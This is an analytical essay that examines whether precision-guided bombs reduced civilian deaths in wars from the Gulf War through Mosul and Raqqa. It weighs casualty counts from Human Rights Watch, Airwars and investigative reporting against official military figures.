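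The list of strategic targets grew during the war from 400 to over 700. Human Rights Watch's *Objects Attacked* attributes this to intelligence staff identifying more targets and to more B-52 and F-117A bombers becoming available. Precision can explain only part of the growth, because the F-117A stealth aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs but the B-52s dropped mostly unguided ones.

Accuracy mattered more in the attack on Iraq's electricity. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the coalition needed only cruise missiles and a little over 200 sorties to cripple the power system. One aircraft with two guided bombs could wreck a power station's transformer yards. By the end of the air campaign, Iraq had less than 5 percent of its pre-war generating capacity. Water-treatment plants and sewage pumps ran on electricity, and their backup generators had little fuel. Sewage flooded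 houses in Baghdad, and the World Health Organization estimated in March that the city's water supply was at 5 percent of its former level. Hospitals lost their vaccine stocks because they could not refrigerate them.

A Harvard team that visited in April and May projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die in the following year, mostly from water-borne disease combined with malnutrition. The projection was based on a nine-day visit and covered the effects of the United Nations embargo as well as the bombing. But if the attacks on electricity caused even a twentieth of those deaths, they killed 8,500 children, nearly three times Middle East Watch's upper limit for the number of people the bombs killed directly. A collateral damage estimate of the kind described earlier would not include these deaths, because it covers only people within reach of the weapon's effects.

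The Pentagon said it could not cut power to command posts and chemical weapons factories while leaving the civilian supply untouched. This is a reasonable defence of some of the strikes, but it does not explain them all. On 30 January the US commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters that a quarter of the generating facilities were out of action and another half degraded, and that the coalition had left some power on for the sake of civilians. Coalition aircraft then bombed two more hydroelectric plants. One Air Force planner later told the Washington Post that the message to Iraqis was to get rid of Saddam Hussein, "and we'll fix your electricity". Allied bombing had already cut off utilities for 20 million Germans in the Second World War, but with precision weapons this kind of attack took less effort. Few civilians died at the moment of impact, which probably made it easier to approve.

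### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from expelling ethnic Albanians from Kosovo. It used about 26,000 weapons, roughly 35 percent of them guided. The count of civilian deaths is much more reliable than the 1991 count because Human Rights Watch could visit the sites. During the war, William Arkin, a military consultant, and Bogdan Ivanisevic, a researcher, built a database of reported incidents from military sources and the Yugoslav and foreign press. That August, they spent about three weeks driving 5,000 kilometres through Serbia and Montenegro, inspected more than 250 sites and interviewed witnesses. They confirmed that NATO had killed between 489 and 528 civilians in 90 incidents. For 69 of those incidents, they had the name of every victim.

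Both sides' figures look unreliable beside those of Human Rights Watch. Yugoslav officials put civilian deaths at no fewer than 1,200 and as many as 5,700, although their detailed files on individual incidents proved largely credible. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said that there had been "only 20 incidents of collateral damage" among more than 23,000 weapons, or fewer than one in a thousand. The 90 confirmed incidents give a rate about four times as high. The only American estimate of the death toll, by contrast, was too high. General Joseph Ralston, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called Serbian civilian casualties "amazingly light" at fewer than 1,500 dead, a ceiling three times the number that Human Rights Watch found.

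Human Rights Watch could identify the weapon in only 28 of the 90 deadly incidents. Guided munitions, a third of all weapons used, were involved in 21 of those 28, or three-quarters. Their share of all 90 incidents is unknown. It would be 23 percent if none of the other 62 involved a guided weapon, which is below the guided share of all weapons used, and 92 percent if all of them did. The 28 are also not a random sample, because they include every attack on a bridge or on targets around Belgrade, where NATO used guided weapons. The 21 incidents do show that guided munitions often killed civilians, and that NATO used them where many civilians were.

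John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, acknowledged 30 incidents to Congress and could explain 16 of them. In ten, NATO damaged its intended target but also killed civilians, as when a guided bomb hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train reached it. In three, somebody had identified the wrong target. In another, planners mistook the Chinese embassy for the building they meant to attack. Equipment failed in only two. Better guidance could therefore have prevented very few of the explained incidents, though the Pentagon had not yet explained the other 14.

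Attacks on convoys and on what crews took to be troops in the field caused only seven incidents, but these were the deadliest. Near Djakovica on 14 April, pilots bombed a convoy that intelligence had identified as military, killing several dozen refugees. Meilinger blames Serb forces for mixing military and civilian vehicles, and asks whether flying lower to see better would have been worth the risk of losing aircraft and perhaps splitting the alliance. That is a fair question, but in asking it he concedes that the height from which crews had to identify their targets was part of the problem, even if their bombs were accurate.

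The target list grew in Kosovo too. NATO hit 53 targets on the first day, mostly air defences and radar sites, and expected a short war. When Yugoslavia did not give in, alliance leaders added military industry, news media and other strategic targets on 23 April. By the end of the war, NATO had attacked over 900 targets. Meanwhile, the share of weapons that were guided fell from more than 90 percent in the early days to 10 to 20 percent by mid-May. The expansion therefore did not depend on a growing supply of guided munitions, although guided munitions may have made leaders more willing to approve targets in cities.

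Deadly incidents rose only slightly after the summit, from 40 in April to 45 in May, even though NATO had stepped up the pace of its attacks and was using mostly unguided weapons. More of the later attacks were on Yugoslav forces in and around Kosovo, and many of those bombs probably fell where there were few civilians, so the small increase isn't evidence that unguided bombs were safer.

### Afghanistan, 2001

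The argument that guided bombs failed to spare civilians relies heavily on Afghanistan. When the bombing began there in October 2001, US forces had more guided munitions, including the satellite-guided JDAM, and more drones than before. Yet Conetta (2002), in *Operation Enduring Freedom*, concluded that the bombing killed more civilians than the Kosovo campaign had, with fewer bombs. His research group, the Project on Defense Alternatives, estimated that the bombing killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians directly, and attributed at least 3,000 further deaths to the effect of the bombing and the war on the country's refugee and famine crises.

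Nobody did for Afghanistan what Arkin and Ivanisevic had done for Kosovo during and just after the war, so these figures come from press reports. Conetta was trying to correct a much higher count by Marc Herold, an American professor, who wrote in Frontline's *The human cost of the war* that at least 3,006 civilians had died by 23 November. Herold drew on newspapers from India, Pakistan, Britain, Canada and Australia, international broadcasters and news agencies, and the Peshawar-based Afghan Islamic Press. In *A Dossier on Civilian Victims of United States' Aerial Bombing of Afghanistan*, he accused the American media of playing down deaths by describing them as Taliban claims or adding that nobody could independently verify them.

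He had a point about the American press, but his own total was probably too high. According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2002), later reports quoted some of the people he had listed as dead. STATS, which checks the media's use of statistics, could confirm only 650 of the deaths he listed and thought that other cases might bring the number to just over 1,000. News organisations that rechecked their own reports confirmed about 700. Conetta had used only sources he considered reliable and left out the Afghan Islamic Press. StrategyPage, though critical of Conetta's group, settled on 700 to 1,300, and his estimate lies in the upper half of that range.

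A lower count would weaken his comparison but might not reverse it. Even 700 deaths would exceed the Kosovo total, though Meilinger cites figures as low as 500, which would make the two campaigns about equally deadly. The count could also be too low, because the conditions for counting were so bad. The American Journalism Review noted that Kosovo is the size of greater Los Angeles, while Afghanistan is almost the size of Texas. A US Navy spokesman told the magazine that the Afghan government had never been centralised and that Taliban members looked like everyone else. Every count based on press reports would miss deaths in villages that no reporter reached. The United States did not supply the missing figures, since nobody had kept a tally, as Traynor pointed out in *Afghans still dying*.

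The most plausible explanation for the higher toll is what US forces were trying to hit. In Kosovo, NATO had mainly attacked air defences, barracks, bridges and factories. In Afghanistan, Human Rights Watch describes US aircraft bombing homes associated with the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and Osama bin Laden, and attacking convoys they believed were carrying leaders. The US military introduced a process for striking "time-sensitive" targets, those that might soon move, with accurate weapons and intelligence only minutes or hours old. A fixed list of buildings mattered less because new targets kept appearing. After a strike in November 2001, the Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke called a building full of suspected leaders a good target and added, "We don't have names."

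This fits Conetta's broader argument that air forces use their improved accuracy to attack riskier targets. But the pursuit of al-Qaeda's leaders followed from the attacks of 11 September, and the United States would surely have pursued them even with worse weapons. An August 2003 Air Force study of the process found that nobody had a way to measure its performance. It also recommended finding out how far technology was shaping doctrine, so the Air Force did not consider the question settled.

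### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq offers the clearest comparison of the four, because the same air forces used the same guided weapons in two different ways within three weeks. US and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs, 19,040 of them guided. A three-person Human Rights Watch team then spent about a month in ten Iraqi cities, examining craters and weapon fragments, interviewing victims and soldiers, and reading thousands of hospital records.

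In the 2003 Iraq war, preplanned strikes on fixed targets apparently killed few civilians. Planners had estimated the collateral damage months before the war. They started with over 11,000 aim points. After review, 24 to 28 targets still had a high expected toll, and aircraft hit 20 of them. Crews bombed at night, used delayed fuses to contain the blast and chose their angle of approach to avoid schools and hospitals. They also mostly avoided power plants, a marked change from 1991, although strikes on power distribution in Nasiriyya caused serious suffering. Only one reported incident resembled the seven attacks on convoys in Kosovo, when a bus was hit while crossing a bridge under attack.

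The United States launched 50 strikes on leaders, none of which killed its target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes, which killed 42 civilians, and concluded that attacks on leaders probably caused more civilian deaths than any other part of the air war.

| Strike | Intended target | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | 1 |
| Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid | 17 |
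| Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein | 18 |
| Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 |

Some of the targeting relied on satellite phones. A phone's GPS chip gave its position to within 100 metres. The bombs dropped on Mansur had a published circular error probable of 13 metres, meaning that half were expected to land within 13 metres of the aim point. The area in which the caller might be was therefore about 60 times the area in which half the bombs would land. Even an exact position would have located the phone, not necessarily its owner, and Iraqi leaders very likely knew that the Americans were tracking their phones. US commanders looked for informants to corroborate the phone data, but the informants were wrong too. One reported a bunker at the Dura farm that did not exist.

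The Mansur strike took 45 minutes from the first report of a meeting to the explosion, including about 12 minutes of flight. US officers praised the speed, but a Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that it had left too little time for an adequate collateral damage estimate. The four 2,000-pound bombs killed 18 people, or 4.5 per bomb, compared with an average of one death for about every 50 weapons in Kosovo.

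The Basra strike involved ordinary inaccuracy as well as bad intelligence. Fox wrote that both bombs were satellite-guided and hit the house. But Human Rights Watch concluded from the craters that they were probably 500-pound laser-guided bombs, the smallest guided bombs then available, and that the first landed in a road a few hundred metres away. The second destroyed the targeted house and the houses on both sides, where two families were sheltering. The neighbours said they had never seen al-Majid in the area.

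The strikes continued after the first dozen failures, partly because nobody had assessed the results in time. An official at US Central Command, which ran the war, called the damage assessment process "broken" and said it could not keep up with the fighting.

Human Rights Watch did not estimate total deaths, so its contrast between strikes on fixed targets and strikes on leaders is a well-informed judgement rather than a calculation. Its investigators chose sites partly from press reports and may have missed unreported strikes on fixed targets. Neither side admitted causing the explosions in two Baghdad markets on 26 and 28 March, which killed more than 70 people, well over the number killed in the four strikes on leaders. American and British officials suggested that Iraqi air-defence missiles had fallen back on the city. Conetta calculated that coalition weapons capable of such damage outnumbered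 Iraqi ones by up to six to one, and that a falling missile would have required several separate failures. He concluded that a coalition weapon was perhaps ten times as likely to be responsible. If he is right, coalition weapons that missed their targets still killed many people in 2003.

### Deaths per thousand munitions

Dividing the deaths by the number of weapons gives the following.

| Campaign | Munitions | Civilians killed by air attack | Deaths per 1,000 munitions |
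|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 230,000 | At most 2,500–3,000 | At most 11–13 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 26,000 | 489–528 | 19–20 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Fewer than in Kosovo | 1,000–1,300 | More than 38 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 29,199 | No separate count | Unknown |

The figure for Afghanistan is a minimum, calculated by dividing 1,000 deaths by the 26,000 weapons used in Kosovo. For Iraq in 2003, the Associated Press found at least 3,420 civilian deaths in the records of 60 of the country's 124 hospitals, but this count includes people killed in ground fighting. If bombs caused one in ten of these deaths, the ratio would be about 12 deaths per 1,000 weapons, similar to 1991. If they caused one in three, it would be 39, similar to Afghanistan.

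The ratio in the table is a poor measure of precision, so its rise alongside the guided share is weak evidence against guided bombs. Much of the bombing in 1991 fell on troops in the desert, where almost any bomb would have spared civilians. A 500-pound bomb counts the same as a 2,000-pound one, and a cluster bomb with hundreds of bomblets counts as one munition. The death counts come from refugee interviews, a field survey and newspaper reports respectively, which differ in how likely they are to miss a death.

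A more serious problem with measuring deaths per munition is that guided weapons destroy a target with fewer bombs. Suppose destroying a bridge takes either 100 unguided bombs, which kill ten civilians, or two guided bombs, which kill two. Switching to guided bombs saves eight lives, but deaths per thousand munitions rise from 100 to 1,000. Deaths per target destroyed would be a much fairer measure, but no comparable figures exist for the four campaigns.

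The comparison between the Kosovo and Afghanistan wars is more reliable than the ratios because it doesn't depend on the number of bombs. By Conetta's figures, about twice as many civilians died in Afghanistan, even though Human Rights Watch notes that most attacks there took place in relatively remote areas. This is good evidence that using more guided weapons does not guarantee fewer deaths, but it isn't evidence that guided weapons killed more civilians than unguided ones would have against the same houses and convoys.

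### The comparison with Korea and Vietnam

Defenders of air power prefer to compare these campaigns with earlier wars. Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history, argues that civilian deaths have dropped dramatically since Vietnam, and credits guided munitions, cautious rules of engagement and better sensors and communications. For Vietnam he uses estimates by the political scientist Guenter Lewy, who attributed a quarter of civilian deaths to air attack and three-quarters, more than 440,000, to fighting on land and from the sea. That implies that air attack killed nearly 150,000 civilians, around 50 times the upper limit for the Gulf War and 300 times the toll in Kosovo. Meilinger says that many civilians also died in Korea but that the statistics are unreliable, so a sharp fall since that war is plausible but cannot be measured.

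The fall in civilian deaths since Vietnam is too large for counting errors to explain, but it is unclear how much of it was due to accuracy. The air war in Vietnam lasted for years and involved several million tons of bombs. Middle East Watch's upper limit for 1991 works out to 36 deaths per thousand tons. At that rate, about four million tons would have killed as many people as Lewy's figures imply for Vietnam. Deaths per ton may therefore have fallen much less than total deaths, which would not be surprising, since more than nine-tenths of the tonnage in 1991 was unguided.

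Guided bombs cannot have saved many lives in 1991 just by replacing unguided ones, because they replaced so few. They may have saved more by shortening the campaign, since they could destroy the kinds of bridges, bunkers and command posts that earlier air forces had bombed repeatedly in only a few sorties. The short ground war and the decision not to treat city centres as targets in themselves also kept the death toll down.

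Meilinger's other comparison, with ground weapons, is harder to dispute. Human Rights Watch concluded from 2003 hospital records that ground fighting caused the vast majority of civilian deaths. In Nasiriyya, where more than 400 civilians died, small-arms fire in a crowded neighbourhood caused most of the casualties. In Hilla, cluster munitions fired from the ground caused 90 percent of civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeter, by then at Human Rights Watch, called air power "probably the most discriminate weapon that exists". But many of the bombs dropped in 2003 were clearing the way for the troops who did most of the killing, so the air campaign can't be counted as an alternative to the ground war.

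## What happened when precision strikes became routine?

In the war against Islamic State, which began in 2014, about 95 percent of the munitions that American-led coalition aircraft released were guided, according to Airwars' *Death in the city* (2018). Few unguided bombs were left to replace, so better guidance could no longer reduce civilian deaths much. The number of strikes kept growing. Conetta counts more than 220,000 US bombs in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria up to 2020, over seven times the number that US and British aircraft dropped in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

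### From named leaders to suspicious behaviour

Armed drones released only a small share of these weapons, but they let the United States keep striking for years in countries where it had few or no troops. The CIA aimed the first such strikes, in Yemen in 2002 and Pakistan from 2004, at men it could name. From 2008 it also carried out signature strikes in Pakistan, choosing targets by their behaviour. The number of strikes there rose steeply to a peak in 2010 and then declined.

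Behaviour seen from the air is easy to misread. *Playing a blinder*, a series of blog posts on the drone wars, summarises cases that Larry Lewis, the former Joint Staff analyst, found in Afghanistan. US forces saw men digging drainage ditches and thought they were insurgents burying a bomb, or assumed that everyone near a suspect was also an enemy.

There are enough figures for Pakistan to compare harm per strike with total harm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group of reporters that tracked the strikes, estimated that they killed an average of more than three civilians each under George W. Bush and less than one under Barack Obama. It counted at least 416 civilians killed in 383 strikes from 2004 to 2013. If about 50 of those strikes took place under Bush and killed an average of three civilians each, they killed about 150 in total. The other 333 strikes, under Obama,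 then killed about 266 civilians, or 0.8 per strike. On these rough figures, civilian deaths per strike fell by nearly three-quarters, but total deaths rose by about three-quarters because there were almost seven times as many strikes.

Total civilian harm rose even though the average strike became safer, but this doesn't show that greater safety caused the increase in strikes. The weapons also weren't the only reason strikes became safer, since the later part of the improvement coincided with stricter rules, including a requirement of near certainty that no civilian would die.

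American officials gave far lower death tolls. In 2011 John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had recently not been "a single collateral death". In 2013 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said drones typically killed a single-digit number of civilians a year. In July 2016 the White House acknowledged that strikes outside war zones had killed as many as 116 civilians. PKSOI's *Drone Case Study* (2020), from a US Army institute, describes this disclosure as an attempt at transparency.

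The independent minimum counts of civilian deaths in Pakistan are close once people of unknown status are included. For the years to 2013, the New America Foundation, an American think tank, listed at least 258 civilians, compared with the Bureau's lower estimate of 416. It listed another 198 of the dead separately as "unknown". Under international law, a person of doubtful status is presumed to be a civilian, and adding the 198 brings the total to 456. The Pakistani government told a United Nations investigator that it had confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and thought another 200 probable. The Bureau's upper estimate was 951, but it considered the lower end of its range more likely.

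The American figures were probably lower for two reasons. One is the practice, described earlier, of counting men of military age as combatants by default. The other is that a force that mistakes civilians for fighters will also record them as dead fighters, and drone footage seldom reveals the error. In July 2008 a US military spokesman denied that air strikes in the Afghan district of Deh Bala had harmed anyone but militants. A US inquiry later confirmed that the strikes had killed dozens of people walking to a wedding. US forces learned of the mistake because local people found and identified the bodies. Identifying the dead this way was harder in Pakistan's tribal areas, where few outsiders could go. The lack of access also made the independent counts less reliable, since reporters could miss deaths or repeat inflated claims.

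### Drones compared with manned aircraft

A classified study found that drone strikes in Afghanistan harmed civilians more often than jet strikes did, even though drones can watch a target for hours before firing. Lewis compared the two using military records of strikes and casualties from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the published summary, drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same.

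*Playing a blinder* reports Lewis's later explanation that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties. Drone strikes therefore harmed civilians about ten times as often as jet strikes, but when either did, it harmed about the same number of people.

Drones released only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft used in Afghanistan during the period. If engagements divided in the same proportion, a tenfold risk per engagement would make drones responsible for between a third and two-fifths of the incidents, a very large share for so few weapons but still less than that of manned aircraft. The tenfold risk therefore does not mean that drones caused ten times as many casualties, although many press reports, including Kelly's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*, put it that way.

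Training is the best-supported explanation. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, then head of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote that drone operators and analysts had little training in how to avoid civilian harm. Holewinski told the Guardian that pilots of manned aircraft had lowered their civilian casualty rates after they received clear directives and training. In Popular Science's *What's next for the drone war?*, Lewis complains that officials focus on "platform and not process", praising the aircraft and neglecting how people use it.

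Technical limits may have contributed. *Playing a blinder* quotes Mark Gubrud, who points out that drones carry the same sensors and guided weapons as the aircraft they replace. But their crews watch the video over a satellite link that degrades the picture, adds a delay and sometimes cuts out, so an order to call off an attack may come too late.

The true ratio could be lower or higher. If commanders used drones more often against suspects in villages and jets more often against fighters in open country, part of the difference would come from the missions rather than the aircraft. Outsiders can't check this because the full study is classified. But drones also often find targets that other aircraft then attack. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Uruzgan province followed three vehicles that it believed were carrying Taliban fighters. Officers were preparing to have the vehicles stopped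 and checked, but two attack helicopters fired first and killed 15 to 21 civilians. When a drone crew's error leads to a strike like this, the casualties count against manned aircraft, so the true gap could be larger than tenfold.

Lewis did not expect the same ratio to hold in other wars, but the study is still good evidence against the assumption, which Obama made in a 2013 speech, that drones are safer for civilians than conventional aircraft because they are more precise.

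### Strikes that killed no civilians

Even a strike that kills only fighters can harm the people living nearby. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* (2026), by the political scientist Aidan Milliff and three colleagues, measures one such harm with more than 12 billion mobile phone records from Yemen. The records came from one of the country's largest carriers and covered nearly half of all adults for 32 months. The researchers compared where people were and whom they called just before and just after each of 74 drone strikes in populated areas between January 2010 and October 2012. Civilians could not predict when a strike would come, so a sudden change right after one was probably a response to it.

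On average, about 5 percent of the people near a strike left the area within 24 hours, or 4,500 people in the data. More than a fifth of those who left were still away a month later. Strikes that killed civilians drove out more people, but those that killed none also caused significant displacement. In March 2012, for example, a midnight strike near Ja'ar killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, by the Bureau's count, no civilians. About 5 percent of the people nearby left within a day.

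The researchers also looked at five other attacks and explosions in Yemen, including the bombing of the presidential palace, and found that only 1.7 percent of people nearby left. They think the difference comes from fear of an unseen weapon that can return without warning. This is plausible, but five events are too few for a strong comparison, and people near a palace or a police academy may have had less reason to leave than people in a town where al-Qaeda was fighting.

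Better accuracy would do little to prevent displacement. If roughly 5 percent of the neighbours flee after a strike whether or not it kills a civilian, more strikes will displace more people, however precise the strikes become. Collateral damage estimates do not include displacement.

### Mosul

In Mosul and Raqqa, coalition aircraft and artillery supported local forces fighting their way through cities full of trapped civilians. The battle for Mosul, in northern Iraq, lasted from October 2016 to July 2017. Coalition officials told Airwars that their air and artillery units had fired more than 29,000 munitions into the city. The Associated Press estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians died, at least a third of them in coalition or Iraqi attacks. Islamic State also used artillery, mortars and over 700 car bombs. Airwars attributes between 1,066 and 1,579 deaths to the coalition, but considers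 this a serious underestimate because researchers often couldn't tell whose weapon had killed someone.

Fox cites similar totals for Mosul but writes that many of the organisations that produced them blame coalition and Iraqi strikes alone. The Associated Press's breakdown doesn't support that. His figures for the destruction are less disputed: more than 40,000 homes, over 10 million tons of rubble and 900,000 people driven from the city.

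For the last five months of the battle, Airwars could compare the coalition's munitions with the deaths local sources blamed on it. Some of the June figures below are calculated from Airwars's percentage changes.

| Month (2017) | Coalition munitions | Alleged civilian deaths | Alleged deaths per 1,000 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | 1,308 | 238 |
| April | 3,400 | 743 | 219 |
| May | 3,400 | 740 | 218 |
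| June | About 4,100 | About 870 | About 210 |
| July | 1,113 | 796 | 715 |

From March to June, the number of deaths per munition barely changed, so total deaths rose and fell with the number of munitions used. In July the ratio more than tripled. By then the fighting had reached the last streets of the Old City, where Iraqi police were also firing large numbers of unguided rockets. Local people could easily have blamed the coalition for deaths that others caused. The table uses allegations, which far exceed the deaths that Airwars attributes to the coalition, so the trend in the ratio is more informative than its size.

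Airwars concludes that population density and the intensity of bombardment largely determine how many civilians die in a city, and that precision alone does not lower the toll. The data fit the first claim well but don't establish the second, because nearly all the coalition's air weapons were guided in every month. The table therefore doesn't show how many people the same number of unguided bombs would have killed.

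An accurate strike may still fail to protect civilians in a crowded city. On 17 March 2017, US forces targeted two snipers on a roof in the al-Jadida district. To limit the damage, they chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse, as the collateral damage method recommends. The building collapsed and more than 100 civilians died. The coalition said that it had not known civilians were there and that the bomb had set off explosives stored inside. Some residents disputed the claim about explosives.

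Fox describes "morale strikes" in Mosul, in which coalition aircraft attacked unimportant objects to encourage Iraqi troops who were reluctant to advance. He also quotes a US Army review which found that blast often failed to dislodge Islamic State fighters, who moved only when shrapnel or direct fire forced them out. This supports his claim that accurate strikes often had to be repeated, at least in a city of dense concrete buildings.

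### Raqqa

The assault on Raqqa, Islamic State's capital in Syria, ran from June to October 2017, and American forces carried out almost all the air strikes. The coalition reported firing more than 20,000 munitions at the city, where as many as 100,000 civilians were trapped at the start. It counted 178 civilian deaths, but *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports that Amnesty International and Airwars gathered the names of 1,000 victims, verified 641 deaths on the ground and estimated the full toll at 1,600.

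If 1,600 civilians died in Raqqa, the coalition killed about 80 for every thousand munitions it used there, four times the rate in Kosovo, where only a third of the weapons were guided. But many of the munitions in Raqqa were artillery shells, most of them apparently unguided. An adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that US Marines had fired 30,000 rounds in five months, more than the coalition's total for all weapons. Residents told Amnesty that the shells hit whole streets. The death toll therefore can't be blamed on guided bombs alone, and is better evidence that precision bombing in a city may come with a lot of imprecise shelling.

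The Pentagon commissioned RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022), a study of the battle. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), the researchers did not accuse the coalition of breaking the laws of war. They found that US forces had followed procedures stricter than the law requires, and they blamed most of the harm on conditions in the city and poor intelligence.

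RAND's researchers did, however, criticise decisions made before any crew chose a target. In May 2017 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, announced "annihilation tactics", which meant surrounding Islamic State's fighters so that they could not escape. RAND concluded that encircling Raqqa probably increased civilian harm, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. The United States also relied on a lightly equipped Kurdish-led militia instead of sending many troops of its own. Fox quotes the researchers' judgement that this "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population". A collateral damage estimate for a single strike would not reflect either decision.

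RAND estimated that the battle for Raqqa left 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*. Airwars compares this destruction with Russia's bombing of Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta. Only about 5 percent of Russian munitions in Syria were guided, but the estimated civilian death tolls from Russian and coalition attacks were similar. Local monitors blamed Russia for at least 7,000 civilian deaths, and Airwars attributed 6,250 to 9,600 to the coalition in Iraq and Syria together.

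The similarity is evidence against the expectation that guided weapons would keep the total low. It is much weaker evidence about harm per strike, because nobody outside Russia knows how many bombs it dropped. The two totals also come from different methods, and Russian aircraft often operated alongside Syrian ones, which makes their victims hard to separate. Russia was also accused of deliberately bombing hospitals, so accurate weapons would not necessarily have made its campaign less deadly.

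### What the Pentagon's records missed

Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter, spent years comparing the military's accounts of strikes with what she found at the sites. In 2017 she and Anand Gopal published a survey of parts of northern Iraq. According to Airwars, they found that civilian deaths there were more than 31 times the official figure. The New York Times then obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential reviews of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, out of at least 2,866 written between 2014 and 2018. Military reviewers had judged 216 of the allegations credible.

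In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) looked for patterns in these files and visited the sites of 60 credible cases, along with about three dozen that reviewers had rejected or not yet assessed. The causes of harm found at the sites differed from those recorded in the files. Harm from a single strike can have more than one cause, so the shares overlap.

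| Cause | In the Pentagon's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents; nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failure to notice civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases; nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians entering the area after release | More than half of cases; 10% of casualties | No figure |

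Misidentification accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries at the sites (Khan does not separate the two), but it appears in only 4 percent of the Pentagon's cases. The most common problem in the files was a civilian walking or driving into view after the crew had fired. Video shows these people but not families inside a building, and reviewers who still believe the dead were fighters do not record a misidentification.

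Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, is an extreme case. In July 2016 US special forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. Their later investigation accepted that 7 to 24 civilians might have been among the dead. Khan's team collected names and concluded that the bombs had hit houses where villagers were sheltering from the fighting and killed more than 120 of them. Villagers said that drones had flown overhead for weeks, which reassured them because they assumed the coalition knew they were there.

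Other errors occurred because analysts saw what they expected to see in the video. In November 2016 a US task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa. It mistook white bags in a compound for ammonium nitrate and reflections from a nearby building for secondary explosions. The military's own review found that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. Sometimes analysts looked for civilians for as little as 11 seconds before deciding that none were present. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance.

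A low casualty limit did not protect civilians when the estimate was wrong. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, under rules that barred strikes expected to kill any civilians. American planners had reworked the attack until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The factory's explosives then blew up, sending a visible shock wave more than 750 feet across the area. As many as 70 people died, many of them from displaced families living in nearby buildings.

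Khan's percentages apply only to strikes that had already drawn a report of civilian harm, so they can't give the average harm of all strikes. In 2017, residents near Raqqa told Human Rights Watch that many strikes had hit Islamic State's bases or fighters with relatively little harm to civilians, while others had killed many civilians. Khan's sites were not a random sample either, and a few disasters as large as Tokhar can dominate the casualty shares. But the gap between 4 and 17 percent of incidents does not depend on the size of those disasters, and its direction is what one would expect if reviewers seldom recognise misidentification.

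The reviews were poorly suited to finding such errors. Across all 1,311 files, investigators visited a strike site only once and interviewed survivors or witnesses only twice. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that reviewers dropped an allegation of 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they couldn't find the place. Khan's team found it on Google Maps under the spelling "Sihah". By 2021 the military had acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, less than a quarter of the minimum that Airwars had estimated three years earlier.

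The way the military classified the dead also lowered its count of civilian deaths. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, after which an analyst wrote that the aircraft had "just dropped on 50 women and children". The military counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It left another 60 unclassified, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes fought.

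Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, told the Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that Islamic State fighters hid among civilians and used them as shields. Both points are true, and both problems limit what accurate weapons can achieve. Lewis was harsher, telling Khan that new weapons had made it possible to attack in city streets, but "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians." His opinion is informed, but the files don't show which strikes commanders would have refused with older weapons.

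### Other ways of taking the cities

Coalition leaders usually defended the campaign by pointing to its accuracy and the care taken in it. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded it during both battles, challenged critics to find a more precise air campaign in history. Baldor reports that when RAND's study appeared, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that no other military worked as hard to reduce civilian harm, "and yet we still cause it". Neither statement addresses the complaint that the total was too high. A former senior official in the campaign told Khan that he had stopped calling it the most precise in history after seeing what was left of Raqqa.

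The stronger defence is that other ways of taking the cities would have killed more people. Leaving the cities to Islamic State was dangerous for the inhabitants, and someone had to drive out fighters who had mined streets and were holding civilians as shields. Without air support, the local forces would probably have relied even more on artillery and improvised rockets, which in Mosul they fired into crowded districts with little accuracy. Ground combat had also caused most of the civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003. A guided bomb very likely killed fewer civilians than the shelling needed to destroy the same building would have.

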